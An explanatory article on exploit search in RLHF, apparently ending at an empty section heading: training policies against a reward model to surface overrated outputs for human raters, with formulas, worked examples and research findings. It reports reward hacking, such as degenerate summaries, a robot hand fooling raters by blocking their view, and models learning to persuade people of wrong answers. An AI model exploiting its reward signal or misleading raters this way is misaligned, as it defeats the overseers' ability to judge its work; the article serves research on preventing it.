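# Active preference learning for RLHF: showing human raters the behaviour that best exploits the reward model

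## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to exploit one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It uses two neural networks. The policy produces the behaviour, such as moving a simulated robot, playing a video game or answering a question. The reward model gives each piece of behaviour a score, which should predict what a person would think of it. Developers train the reward model on a sample of human judgements and then adjust the policy until its behaviour scores well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat as systems trained with RLHF.

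The reward model's score is a prediction, so it can be wrong. A policy trained hard to score well tends to settle on behaviour that the reward model overrates. In active preference learning, developers address this by asking people to judge the cases that should correct the reward model most. In a variant called exploit search here, they train a policy against the current reward model, show people the overrated behaviour that results, and add their judgements to the reward model's training data.

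A trajectory is one complete piece of behaviour, either a sequence of states and actions or a language model's response to a prompt. The rater is the person whose judgement the reward model should predict. A label is one recorded judgement, usually which of two trajectories the rater prefers.

### Why people compare

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a formula written in advance that turns measurements of behaviour into a number. A video game's score can serve as one, but most tasks have no ready-made equivalent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which popularised the modern method of learning from human preferences, gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how. A rough formula can reward the wrong behaviour.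 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites agents that piled up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid losing points.

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define or demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 human comparisons of short video clips, which took less than an hour of human time. Scoring everything by hand would have been impractical, since such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Because a reward model scored behaviour in the rater's place, people judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

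Raters are asked to compare behaviours rather than score them because, as Christiano and colleagues found, people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports the same difficulty in early trials. However, a comparison does not record how much better the winner was. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, where they overlook its merits. B averages 4, but A wins most of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on them will rank A higher.

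### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of trajectory A. The Bradley–Terry model then sets

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, while a difference of 1 gives about 73%, 2 gives about 88%, and 5 gives more than 99%. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

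Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The loss for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. If the model scored A higher than B by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B, so surprising labels change the scores more. The formula assumes that raters almost never err when the gap is large. People do make such mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

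Only differences between scores matter here. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so developers must set the zero point by convention. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and set the average score of the human-written summaries to 0. A more serious limitation is that the labels constrain only the scores of trajectories similar to those that raters compared. The scores of less similar trajectories are extrapolated. Two reward models with the same training data can behave very differently when the inputs shift, a problem that *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) calls underspecification.

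### The policy's objective

The policy does not train on the score alone. The usual objective, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives in the same form as the early papers, is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is the response that the policy π gives to it, and π_ref is a reference policy, often the same model before reinforcement learning began. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as they part. The number β sets the price. With β at 0.1, a response that the policy has made ten times likelier than it was under the reference costs 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points.

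Stiennon and colleagues explain that this KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are somewhat reliable. Without the penalty, according to Casper and colleagues, language models often learn to produce nonsense.

The penalty limits the damage from a bad score but does not correct the score. The optimal policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this known form in its experiments. Suppose again that β is 0.1, and that the reward model overrates one response by a single point. The optimal policy is then exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely to produce that response as an equally good one with the same reference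 probability. Raising β to 1 reduces the factor to 2.7, but it weakens the effect of the reward model's correct scores just as much.

### What counts as an exploit

A reward-model exploit is a trajectory that the reward model scores far higher than an informed rater would, with both scores on the same scale. An informed rater has the relevant facts and the time to use them.

Stiennon and colleagues published exploits from a summariser that they had deliberately trained too hard against its reward model. For a Reddit post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics, the summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a plea for help. Posts about a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and a password left saved on a work computer produced much the same text, with the same misspellings and swearing. The summaries still gave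 the rough gist of each post, but no competent rater would call them good.

The definition depends on an informed rater's score, which is unknown until a rater looks at the trajectory. The reward model's own score takes very little compute to obtain, but it can't separate exploitation from good behaviour. Two responses may both score 4 under the reward model, while a rater might give one 3.8 and the other −2. The high score alone doesn't show which response is the exploit, because training is supposed to produce high scores and many of them will belong to good behaviour.

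A high score from a reward model is evidence of quality, but not proof. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through the simplest case, in which the model's score is the true score plus independent random error. Selecting for high scores then favours positive errors as well as real quality. If quality and error are both normally distributed around zero with equal variance, a trajectory that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. On average, half of the score is error, and finding out how much is error in a given case requires a label.

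### Three failures with one name

Writers often call all of this "reward hacking", but they use the term loosely. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies it to several mechanisms, including tampering with the tests or software environment used to measure a model's work. Within RLHF, three failures should be distinguished because a new label from a rater affects each one differently.

In the gymnastics case, the reward model wrongly predicted how a rater would judge the summary. A rater who saw the summary would have rejected it, and training on that label would have lowered its score. Exploit search addresses this kind of failure by finding such outputs and showing them to raters.

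Sometimes the reward model predicts the rater correctly and the rater is mistaken. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself in the raters' line of sight to it, which looked like grasping on a flat image. Labels from those raters would confirm the error. RLHF can also make a language model better at persuading people to accept wrong answers, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recounts.

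The remaining failure is in the policy. Even if every reward during training was correct, a policy can learn to pursue something that was only correlated with reward, and it may pursue it competently once circumstances change. Casper and colleagues call this policy misgeneralisation and count it among the fundamental limits of RLHF. More accurate scores on the training distribution may not reveal it, because the policy behaves as the rater wants there.

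### The overoptimisation curve

If a policy trains against a fixed reward model for long enough, the model's score keeps rising while true quality first rises and then falls. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the score rises while quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained summarisers under KL penalties of varying strength and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

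A few points on a curve aren't enough to establish a law, and human labels are too expensive for the many measurements needed. Gao and colleagues therefore simulated the rater. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called it the "gold" model, and treated its score as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised against the proxies. At every stage they could measure both the proxy's score and the gold score.

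They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest; reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how quickly optimisation raises the true reward at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone by d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then held in an experiment that went up to n = 60,000.

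Independent random error cannot produce this shape. In the simple case above, true quality always rises with the score, though more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's failures outside its training distribution. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more labels also helped. The KL penalty, by contrast, acted much like stopping early. The true score at a given distance was the same with or without it, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

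Aouad and colleagues have since measured how the best achievable gain depends on the number of labels. They used a simulated rater with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), which is so slow that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%. For the smallest proxy, log M fits about equally well, but the results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M.

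Most later experiments also use a simulated rater, both because it is cheaper than human raters and because it provides a true score to compare with the proxy's. The gap between the two scores is the size of the exploit, and the experimenter can measure it on any trajectory. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy, to mimic the fact that human preferences are too complex for the proxy to capture fully. A known reward function can also provide the true score. Christiano and colleagues used the game's own score in some runs, and Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of product reviews.

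Simulating the rater is convenient, but it omits human disagreement and error. Gao's gold model is always consistent, whereas Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four summaries or continuations. More importantly, a simulated rater is right by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people actually want, so results of this kind apply to reward models that mispredict the rater but not to raters who are mistaken.

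### Who chooses what the rater sees

Ways of collecting labels differ in who or what picks the trajectories.

In passive collection, the choice of pairs does not depend on the current reward model or the policy trained on it. The trajectories come from a fixed source, such as the original language model or an existing dataset. The theorem behind the √(log M) law assumes passive collection, because it requires that the pairs be chosen without information about the rewards. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

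In online collection, the current policy generates the trajectories. Throughout training, Ziegler and colleagues sampled responses from the policy, sent them to raters, and retrained the reward model 19 times. The responses shown to raters changed with the policy, but nobody selected them for being especially informative.

Active selection adds a selection rule, a formula that uses the current reward model to decide which of the available trajectories go to raters. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and sent raters the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Their clips came from the current policy, so the collection was both online and active. Exploit search is also active, but it optimises against the current reward model to produce the trajectory that the rater will judge, so it does not depend on a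 revealing trajectory appearing in a sample.

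## How does the loop run, step by step?

The idea behind exploit search slightly predates modern RLHF, and two early papers proposed versions of it without putting them into practice. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) observed that a reward function is usually fixed, while the system trained on it may try anything that scores well. It suggested making the reward function an agent that looks for situations the system rates highly but a human labels as low reward. This agent would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the one it checks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed something closer to the present method, in which developers train agents to find weaknesses in the reward model, have the user review the failures, and add them to the feedback data. It compared this to red teams looking for security holes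 before an attacker does, and warned that the process might require impractically many labels.

### The steps

Written out as an algorithm, the loop runs as follows.

1. Train the reward model on the labels collected so far. In the first round, these usually come from passive collection.
2. Optimise a policy against the reward model, hard enough that it starts to produce trajectories the model overrates.
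3. Choose which of these trajectories the raters will see, for instance the highest-scoring ones.
4. Pair each chosen trajectory with a reference trajectory and ask raters which they prefer.
5. Add the new labels to the old ones.
6. Retrain the reward model on the enlarged set.
7. Either continue training the policy from where it stands, or return it to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights) and train it again on the new reward model.
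8. Stop if the stopping rule allows it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In ordinary RLHF, developers try to stop training before overoptimisation sets in. In step 2, they want to train past that point, at least with a copy of the policy, because a lightly trained policy mostly produces answers on which the rater and the reward model agree. The rater may still prefer the chosen trajectory to the reference, in which case the reward model ranked the two correctly and needs little correction.

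A similar loop predates neural reward models. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), a robot demonstrates a behaviour and an expert ranks it against the best demonstration so far. The algorithm then refits its estimate of the expert's preferences and picks the next behaviour to show. The selection rule was designed to find good behaviour rather than errors, so it picked the demonstration with the best expected outcome after the expert chose between it and the previous best. On two small control problems with a simulated expert, about 15 rankings were enough to match a rival method that started from an expert's own demonstration.

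### A worked example

Suppose that a reward model sees only two features of an answer, its quality q and its length l, and computes

score = a·q + b·l.

Raters care only about quality, so the correct value of b is 0. In every passively collected pair, however, one answer has exactly one more unit of quality and one more unit of length than the other, so their scores differ by a + b. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only score differences, the labels determine the sum of the two weights but not how it is divided between them. If the sum is 2, the correct weights (2, 0) fit the data exactly as well as (1, 1) or (0, 2), the last of which ignores quality. Training usually includes regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which breaks the tie. The usual penalty is on the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when the weights are equal, so the fit is (1, 1).

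Now let the policy choose among three answers. The table gives their scores under the first fit and under the two that follow it.

| Answer | Quality | Length | Score at (1, 1) | Score at (1, 0.18) | Score at (1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.36 | **2.2** |
| B | 0 | 12 | **12** | 2.16 | 1.2 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 9 | **2.44** | 1.8 |

Under the first fit B wins easily, and a policy trained on this reward model will produce it. The developers show B to a rater alongside A, and the rater prefers A. For the reward model to agree, 2a + 2b must exceed 12b, so the length weight must fall below 0.2 of the quality weight. Suppose that the new fit only just manages this, with a ratio of 0.18. (Only the ratio affects the ranking, so the table sets the quality weight to 1. If the sum is still 2, the actual weights are about 1.69 and 0.31.)

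No rater has looked at C, but its score has dropped from 9 to 2.44 because it is too long, like B. That is still higher than A's 2.36, so the policy now moves to C. The developers run a second round, and the rater prefers A again, this time over C. This label requires the length weight to be less than one sixth of the quality weight. A fit with a length weight one tenth of the quality weight satisfies both labels and ranks A first.

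The true loss, measured as the quality the policy gives up by not choosing A, has fallen from 2 to 1 to 0 in two labels. A million more passive pairs would have left it at 2, because every passive pair differs by (1, 1) and would have measured the same sum again.

The number of rounds depends on how strongly training responds to a single label. Akrour and colleagues choose the smallest weights that make the preferred trajectory outscore the other by a fixed margin. In this example, their rule would set the length weight to one eleventh of the quality weight after the label on B alone, and A would rank first one round sooner.

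The example favours exploit search because its reward model has only two weights, so a label on one long answer changes the scores of all long answers. A neural network might instead learn to give lower scores to answers that resemble B in wording or layout, and continue to overrate other long answers.

### What the exploit is compared with

The rater compares two answers, so the usefulness of the label depends on the reference as well as on the exploit. If the developers had paired B with C, the rater would have preferred C, which has a little quality. That label would have required only that the length weight fall below 0.25 times the quality weight, a weaker correction than A provided. If they had paired B with another answer of the same quality and length, the label would have changed nothing, since the two answers always get equal scores.

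This last case can easily arise. The overtrained summariser described earlier wrote nearly the same text for every post, and two samples from such a policy may hardly differ. Yet ordinary RLHF with repeated rounds often draws both responses from the latest policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) do this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, which studies the loop with a simulated rater. This suits their aim of making the reward model accurate on whatever the current policy produces, but it is a poor way to expose a fault that both responses share.

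A better reference scores below the exploit but is still the one the rater prefers, so the label contradicts the reward model. With weights of (1, 1), the model gives B a 99.97% chance of beating A, so the loss on the rater's choice is 8.0. A passive label that agrees with the model's prediction has a loss of 0.13. The exploit label therefore gives training much more to correct.

Akrour and colleagues use the best trajectory so far as the reference, so every label also shows whether the newest behaviour is an improvement. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a response from the starting model, before any reinforcement learning. They pick one that the reward model scores above the starting model's average for that prompt, so that a poor answer does not become the preferred half of the pair.

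Adv-RM, the method from Bukharin and colleagues, carries out most of the loop but leaves out the rater. It marks the reference as preferred in every training pair. Bukharin and colleagues consider the kind of human annotation that Amodei and colleagues had in mind too expensive and difficult, and they argue that their search is reliable enough to do without it. They asked four people to judge pairs from attacks on three leading reward models. Depending on the reward model, the judges rated the supposed exploit as the worse response in 79% to 100% of pairs. At the lower end of that range, automatic labelling would mark down a fair number of answers that were as good as the reference or better. Asking a rater avoids this and bases the labels on human judgement rather than on the assumptions built into the search.

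### Why the old labels stay

The passive labels are still useful in retraining, even though they failed to prevent the exploit. Suppose the developers in the example discard them and fit the reward model only to the rater's choice of A over B. That pair differs by +2 in quality and −10 in length, and the smallest weights that fit it are in the proportion (1, −5). These weights penalise length heavily. A scores −8, while an empty answer, with no quality and no length, scores 0 and beats all three candidates. The passive pairs rule out these weights, because they require the two weights to have a positive sum.

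Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of handling old labels over four rounds. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against 70-million-parameter reward models, and used a 7-billion-parameter model as the simulated rater. Each round added labels on 1,000 instructions. Pooling all the labels gave the highest true scores. Training on a mixed sample of fixed size came second, slightly ahead of using only the latest labels.

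The advantage of pooling may come mostly from having more data. By the fourth round the pooled set is four times as large as either alternative, and Wolf and colleagues connect the result to the known benefit of more training data. When the amount of data was the same, including old labels helped only a little. Their experiment probably understates the danger in the empty-answer case, because it used ordinary samples from each round's policy, which are less one-sided than a set of only exploits. Pooling also makes the compute needed to train the reward model grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

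There is also a case for discarding old labels. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the most recent 3,000 labels, so that new labels would still carry enough weight as the total grew. Otherwise, an exploit label could be one among hundreds of thousands. Its high loss partly compensates for this, and developers can also add more exploits. But Bukharin and colleagues got the best final policy by adding about 1,000 exploit pairs to the original data, and adding more made the policy worse. They suspect that the exploits were too similar to one another and that the reward model overfitted to them.

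Wolf and colleagues train a new reward model in each round instead of updating the previous one, as do Bukharin and colleagues. Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging either the scores or the weights of the reward models from all rounds so far. Neither did clearly better than using the newest model alone, although score averaging improved markedly with larger reward models.

### Continuing, rolling back and stopping

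Retraining corrects the reward model but doesn't change the policy. If developers continue from the same policy, reinforcement learning has to undo the exploit before it can make progress. Wolf and colleagues found that this often fails. Policies that carried on from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average true scores at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long optimisation had also reduced the variety of their outputs, so reinforcement learning had few alternatives to reward. Policies that restarted from the original model in every round improved each time.

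Restarting also discards whatever the policy had learned correctly. Wolf and colleagues tried a compromise in which each round starts from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights. Results improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. Another compromise, which they did not test, is to go back only to the last checkpoint before the exploit appeared.

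The rule for stopping the loop varies. Wolf and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance, while Christiano and colleagues set a budget of labels. Bukharin and colleagues stopped when their search no longer succeeded, after two rounds. Developers can also stop once raters approve of the optimised policy's outputs.

The reward model may still have exploitable errors when the search fails to find any. In the worked example, the loop stops at weights of (1, 0.1) because A now has the highest score of the three candidates, but the reward model still gives some credit for length. An answer with no quality and a length of 23 would score 2.3 and beat A's 2.2. This error is harmless if the policy can't write such an answer, but if it can and the search missed it, the developers have stopped too early. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in Adv-RM, which finds exploits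 by looking for disagreement between reward models and so can miss a response that all of them overrate.

### Three versions of the loop

In ordinary online RLHF, raters label exploits as a by-product. When the policy starts to exploit the reward model, some of the resulting trajectories reach the raters, whose labels then lower the score of that behaviour. Leike and colleagues count this among the main benefits of online feedback, but point out that the feedback is only reactive, because it concerns what the policy has already done.

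The policy continues to receive reward for the exploit until the reward model is corrected. The delay depends on how often raters provide labels. Christiano and colleagues reduced the labelling rate during training, to balance the need for a good reward model at the start against the need to keep adapting it later. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the labelling rate fell to half its initial level after two million time steps. The delay before the first label would therefore be longer for an exploit that appeared late in training than for one that appeared early.

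Adam Gleave, of the research organisation FAR AI, proposed a version with roll-back in 2023, while discussing the organisation's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Developers train the policy on the current reward model and collect human feedback on the result. They then return the policy to its last checkpoint, retrain the reward model, and run the same stretch of training again. They can do this once per checkpoint, or repeat it until people approve of the outcome and then move on.

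The two options give different results in the worked example. The policy first learns to produce B. The developers label B, restore the checkpoint and train again, and the policy learns to produce C. If they allow only one roll-back per checkpoint, they keep the policy that produces C. If they wait for approval, they label C as well, restore the checkpoint again, and keep the policy that learns to produce A. They discard the copies that were rewarded for B and C. Gleave wanted to avoid ever rewarding the surviving policy for the wrong behaviour, and he expected this to require many more labels than ordinary RLHF.

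In Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues train a separate policy, the searcher, only to find errors in the reward model. They reward it for responses that the target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores low. They collect responses throughout the searcher's training, filter them, add the resulting pairs to the data, and retrain the reward model. They then set the searcher aside and use the retrained reward model to train the policy that developers intend to keep. With two rounds of search, the whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF.

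A separate searcher lets developers look for exploits before the main training run begins, and they can reward the searcher for the size of the reward model's error instead of the score alone. It may find faults that an ordinary policy would reach only after very long training, or never. This is useful if the reward model will later face much heavier optimisation, but otherwise some of the labels go to errors that would not have mattered. Roll-back, by contrast, finds the exploits that the main run was about to learn, and misses more distant ones until the policy reaches them.

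## Why do passively collected comparisons leave exploits in place?

In the worked example, passive labels could never reveal the reward model's fault, because every pair differed by one unit of quality and one unit of length. Real datasets are more varied, so the general case against passive collection rests on three other claims: optimisation selects the responses that the reward model overrates, passive labels are scarce in the regions that an optimised policy reaches, and on some problems no practical number of randomly chosen labels is enough.

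### Picking the winner picks its error

Suppose a policy writes 100 equally good responses to a prompt, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation s. The developers keep the response with the highest score. Since the responses don't differ in quality, this is the one with the largest positive error. Its expected error is the expected maximum of 100 normal draws, which the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives as 2.51 standard deviations. The reward model therefore overrates the chosen response by about 2.5s on average.

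The expected maximum has no exact general formula, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation. With n candidates,

expected overestimate ≈ s · (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

This comes to 3.2s for 1,000 candidates and 4.9s for a million. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect in decision analysis. Someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

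Overestimating the winner does harm when an overrated response displaces a better one, but not when the candidates are equally good. How often this harm occurs depends on how far apart the candidates' true values are. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values and errors of standard deviation 1. With a spacing of 1, the best option wins 73% of the time and the winner's expected overestimate is 0.54, compared with 98% and 0.07 for a spacing of 3. A language model can answer most prompts in a vast number of ways, many of them nearly equally good, so its responses are closer to the case with a spacing of 1.

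More labels of any kind reduce s, so this first argument is not an objection to passive labels in particular. In simple statistical models, four times as many labels halve s and therefore the overestimate. Exploit search is less effective here, because a rater's label on the winner corrects one error and the runner-up, which the model overrates by about 2.1s, takes its place. Halving the overestimate this way would take roughly ten labels for a single prompt, and those labels would not improve the reward model on any other prompt.

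Correlated errors change the calculation. If every pair of candidates has errors with correlation ρ, each error splits into a part common to all of them and a part specific to the candidate. The common part raises or lowers all the scores together and can't affect the choice, so selection produces an overestimate of only 2.5s · √(1 − ρ) among 100 candidates. At ρ = 0.75 that is half the original figure. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) makes a similar split for systems that repeatedly test changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. The winner's expected overstatement there is

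(1 − h²) · σ · κ + E[c],

where σ is the spread of the measured values, κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws, h² is the share of the spread that reflects real differences, and c is the shared error. With equally good candidates h² is 0, and the first term is the 2.5s from before.

Errors that only some candidates share matter most for RLHF. Suppose the 100 responses come in ten styles of ten responses each, and the reward model makes the same error on every response in a style. The winner then belongs to the most overrated style, with an expected error of 1.5s, and one label on it is evidence about all ten responses in that style. Some shared errors grow with a feature that the policy controls. In the worked example, the length weight was 1 when it should have been 0, so the error was 12 on answer B and would have been 100 on an answer of length 100. This kind of error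 is not limited to slow growth. Exploit search is therefore most useful when the reward model's errors are systematic, because optimisation then makes them larger and a single label corrects more of them.

### Accurate on the data, wrong where the policy goes

Independent errors make the top-scoring response worse than its score suggests, but no worse than a response picked at random. Real reward models, however, can lead to worse choices as the number of candidates grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model answer school mathematics problems many times and used a reward model to choose among its answers. The share of correct choices peaked at 79.3% but fell to 71.5% when there were 512 answers to choose from. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. They attribute the decline to the reward model being reliable only on typical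 answers. A larger pool contains more atypical ones, and some of those score highly for reasons unrelated to correctness.

Ordinary validation may not reveal this problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a stylised example from outside RLHF, in which an analyst fits a straight line to the outcomes of different treatment levels. The line is accurate and well calibrated, the historical data come from random assignment, and the analyst chooses a treatment using one dataset and evaluates it using another. The line slopes upwards, so the highest level looks best, but its true outcome is zero. The held-out data cannot expose the error because they contain as few observations at that level as the data used to choose it. Similarly, a reward model's accuracy on held-out passive comparisons does not reveal its errors on behaviour that is rare in those comparisons.

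A simple inequality shows when the blind spot matters. Let μ be the distribution that produced the labelled responses, and let C be the largest value, over all responses, of the policy's probability divided by μ's. Then

average error under the policy ≤ C · average error under μ,

where "error" means the size of the reward model's mistake. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) calls a limit on this ratio "global coverage". If C is small, passive labels are enough, because they reduce the average error under μ and the policy's error must follow. If C is huge, the inequality promises nothing.

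For example, suppose the reward model scores only one response wrongly. It overrates that response by 10 points, and μ produces it once in a million draws. The average error under μ is 0.00001, and a dataset of 100,000 pairs would probably not contain the response at all. A policy that always produces that response has an average error of 10. Best-of-16 sampling is much safer, because a response can win only if it appears among the 16 draws. C is therefore at most 16, and the average error is at most 0.00016.

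With reinforcement learning, developers usually limit the KL divergence instead, which restricts the average of the logarithm of this ratio but not its largest value. At a KL divergence of 0.1 on this prompt, the policy can produce the overrated response at most 1.2% of the time, but at a divergence of 6 the maximum rises to 48%. A divergence of 6 is within the range used in practice, since Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 on one of their tasks and 10 on another.

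*The Importance of Online Data* also defines a weaker condition, local coverage, which limits the ratio only for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference. It proves that local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning with a KL limit, whereas methods that fit the policy directly to a fixed set of comparisons need global coverage. "Online" in the title refers to responses that the policy generates during training, not to new human labels, so the theorem is a point in favour of passive collection. But the condition is hard to meet. In the example above, a divergence of 6 already allows a ratio of nearly half a million.

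However, these are worst-case guarantees that treat each response as unrelated to the others. A neural network trained on typical responses may also score unusual ones correctly, so poor coverage makes exploits possible but not certain.

### Which errors do the damage?

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out which of a reward model's errors affect the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β. They convert true quality and score into ranks from 0 to 1 among the reference policy's responses, and assume that equally good responses always get the same score. The policy's expected quality is a weighted average of the true quality at each score level u, with weights proportional to exp(u/β). At β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half carries less than 1%. Errors on low-scoring responses have little effect because the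 policy rarely produces those responses.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation comes mainly from failing to tell excellent responses from merely great ones. They calculate that once the policy has moved a moderate distance from the reference, a reward model guides the policy nearly as well as a perfect one would, as long as it ranks the best tenth of responses correctly, even if it misjudges the rest.

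This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about scores. The weights depend on a response's score, and a high score implies high quality only if no poor response scores well. The gymnastics summary was poor and scored very highly. Under the assumption, every equally poor summary would have had to score just as highly. An error among excellent responses is also not much like an exploit. If the reward model reverses the order of the best tenth and makes no other mistake, the response it scores highest is still better than 90% of what the reference policy writes. The exponential weights are a reason to label the responses that the reward model scores highest, as exploit search does, but they don't show that those responses will be good.

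*Chasing the Tail* used rubrics, which are weighted lists of yes-or-no criteria, instead of a reward model trained on comparisons. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results. On medical prompts, a policy trained with the initial rubrics beat a baseline model 21.7% of the time. Refining each rubric with a pair of answers from a weaker outside model raised this to 22.4%, and using a pair from a stronger one raised it to 26.5%. Using four varied pairs from strong models raised it to 34.4% and delayed overoptimisation but did not prevent it. All these answers came from other models, so the gain did not come from searching for the policy's own exploits. But the method was partly active, because when refinement was repeated, each round compared the two answers that the current rubric scored highest.

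### A problem that random prompts cannot solve

When coverage is poor, passively collected labels are no longer guaranteed to work, though they still may. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem on which they fail.

There are N prompts, each with two possible responses, and the first response is always better. As in the worked example, the reward model has two weights, and a label depends only on the difference between the two responses' features. This difference is (−1/2, √3/2) on one prompt, b, and (1, 0) on all the others. The true weights are α · (1/2, √3/2), where α sets the scale of the rewards, so the better response has a true reward α/2 higher on every prompt, including b.

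The developers draw T prompts at random, with T much smaller than N, and probably never draw b. All their labels then concern the first weight. Das and colleagues set α = 2 log(N − 1), large enough that raters will probably choose the better response every time. When every label agrees, the best fit makes the first weight as large as possible. The weight vector's length is capped at α, so the fit is (α, 0). This ranks the responses correctly on N − 1 prompts. On b it scores the worse response higher by α/2, and a policy that follows it loses α/2 of true reward.

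The failure occurs with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. With a million prompts (N) and 10,000 labels (T), this probability is at least 98%, and the loss on b is about 13.8 points.

The theorem concerns the loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over the million prompts, the loss is about 0.000014 points, which most developers would accept unless a bad answer to b could do serious harm. The theorem also requires that there be far fewer labels than prompts and that the reward scale grow with the number of prompts. Das and colleagues note that the problem becomes trivial once there are enough labels to cover every prompt.

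Exploit search on randomly chosen prompts would fail in the same way, because the theorem holds however the developers choose the two responses, provided that they choose the prompts at random. Searching for the prompt with the largest predicted lead would not help either, because the reward model predicts a lead of α on the ordinary prompts and only α/2 on b. Das and colleagues instead choose the prompt and pair about which the reward model is most uncertain. This method soon selects b, since no label has yet tested the second weight, and they prove that the worst-case loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

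### Early experiments

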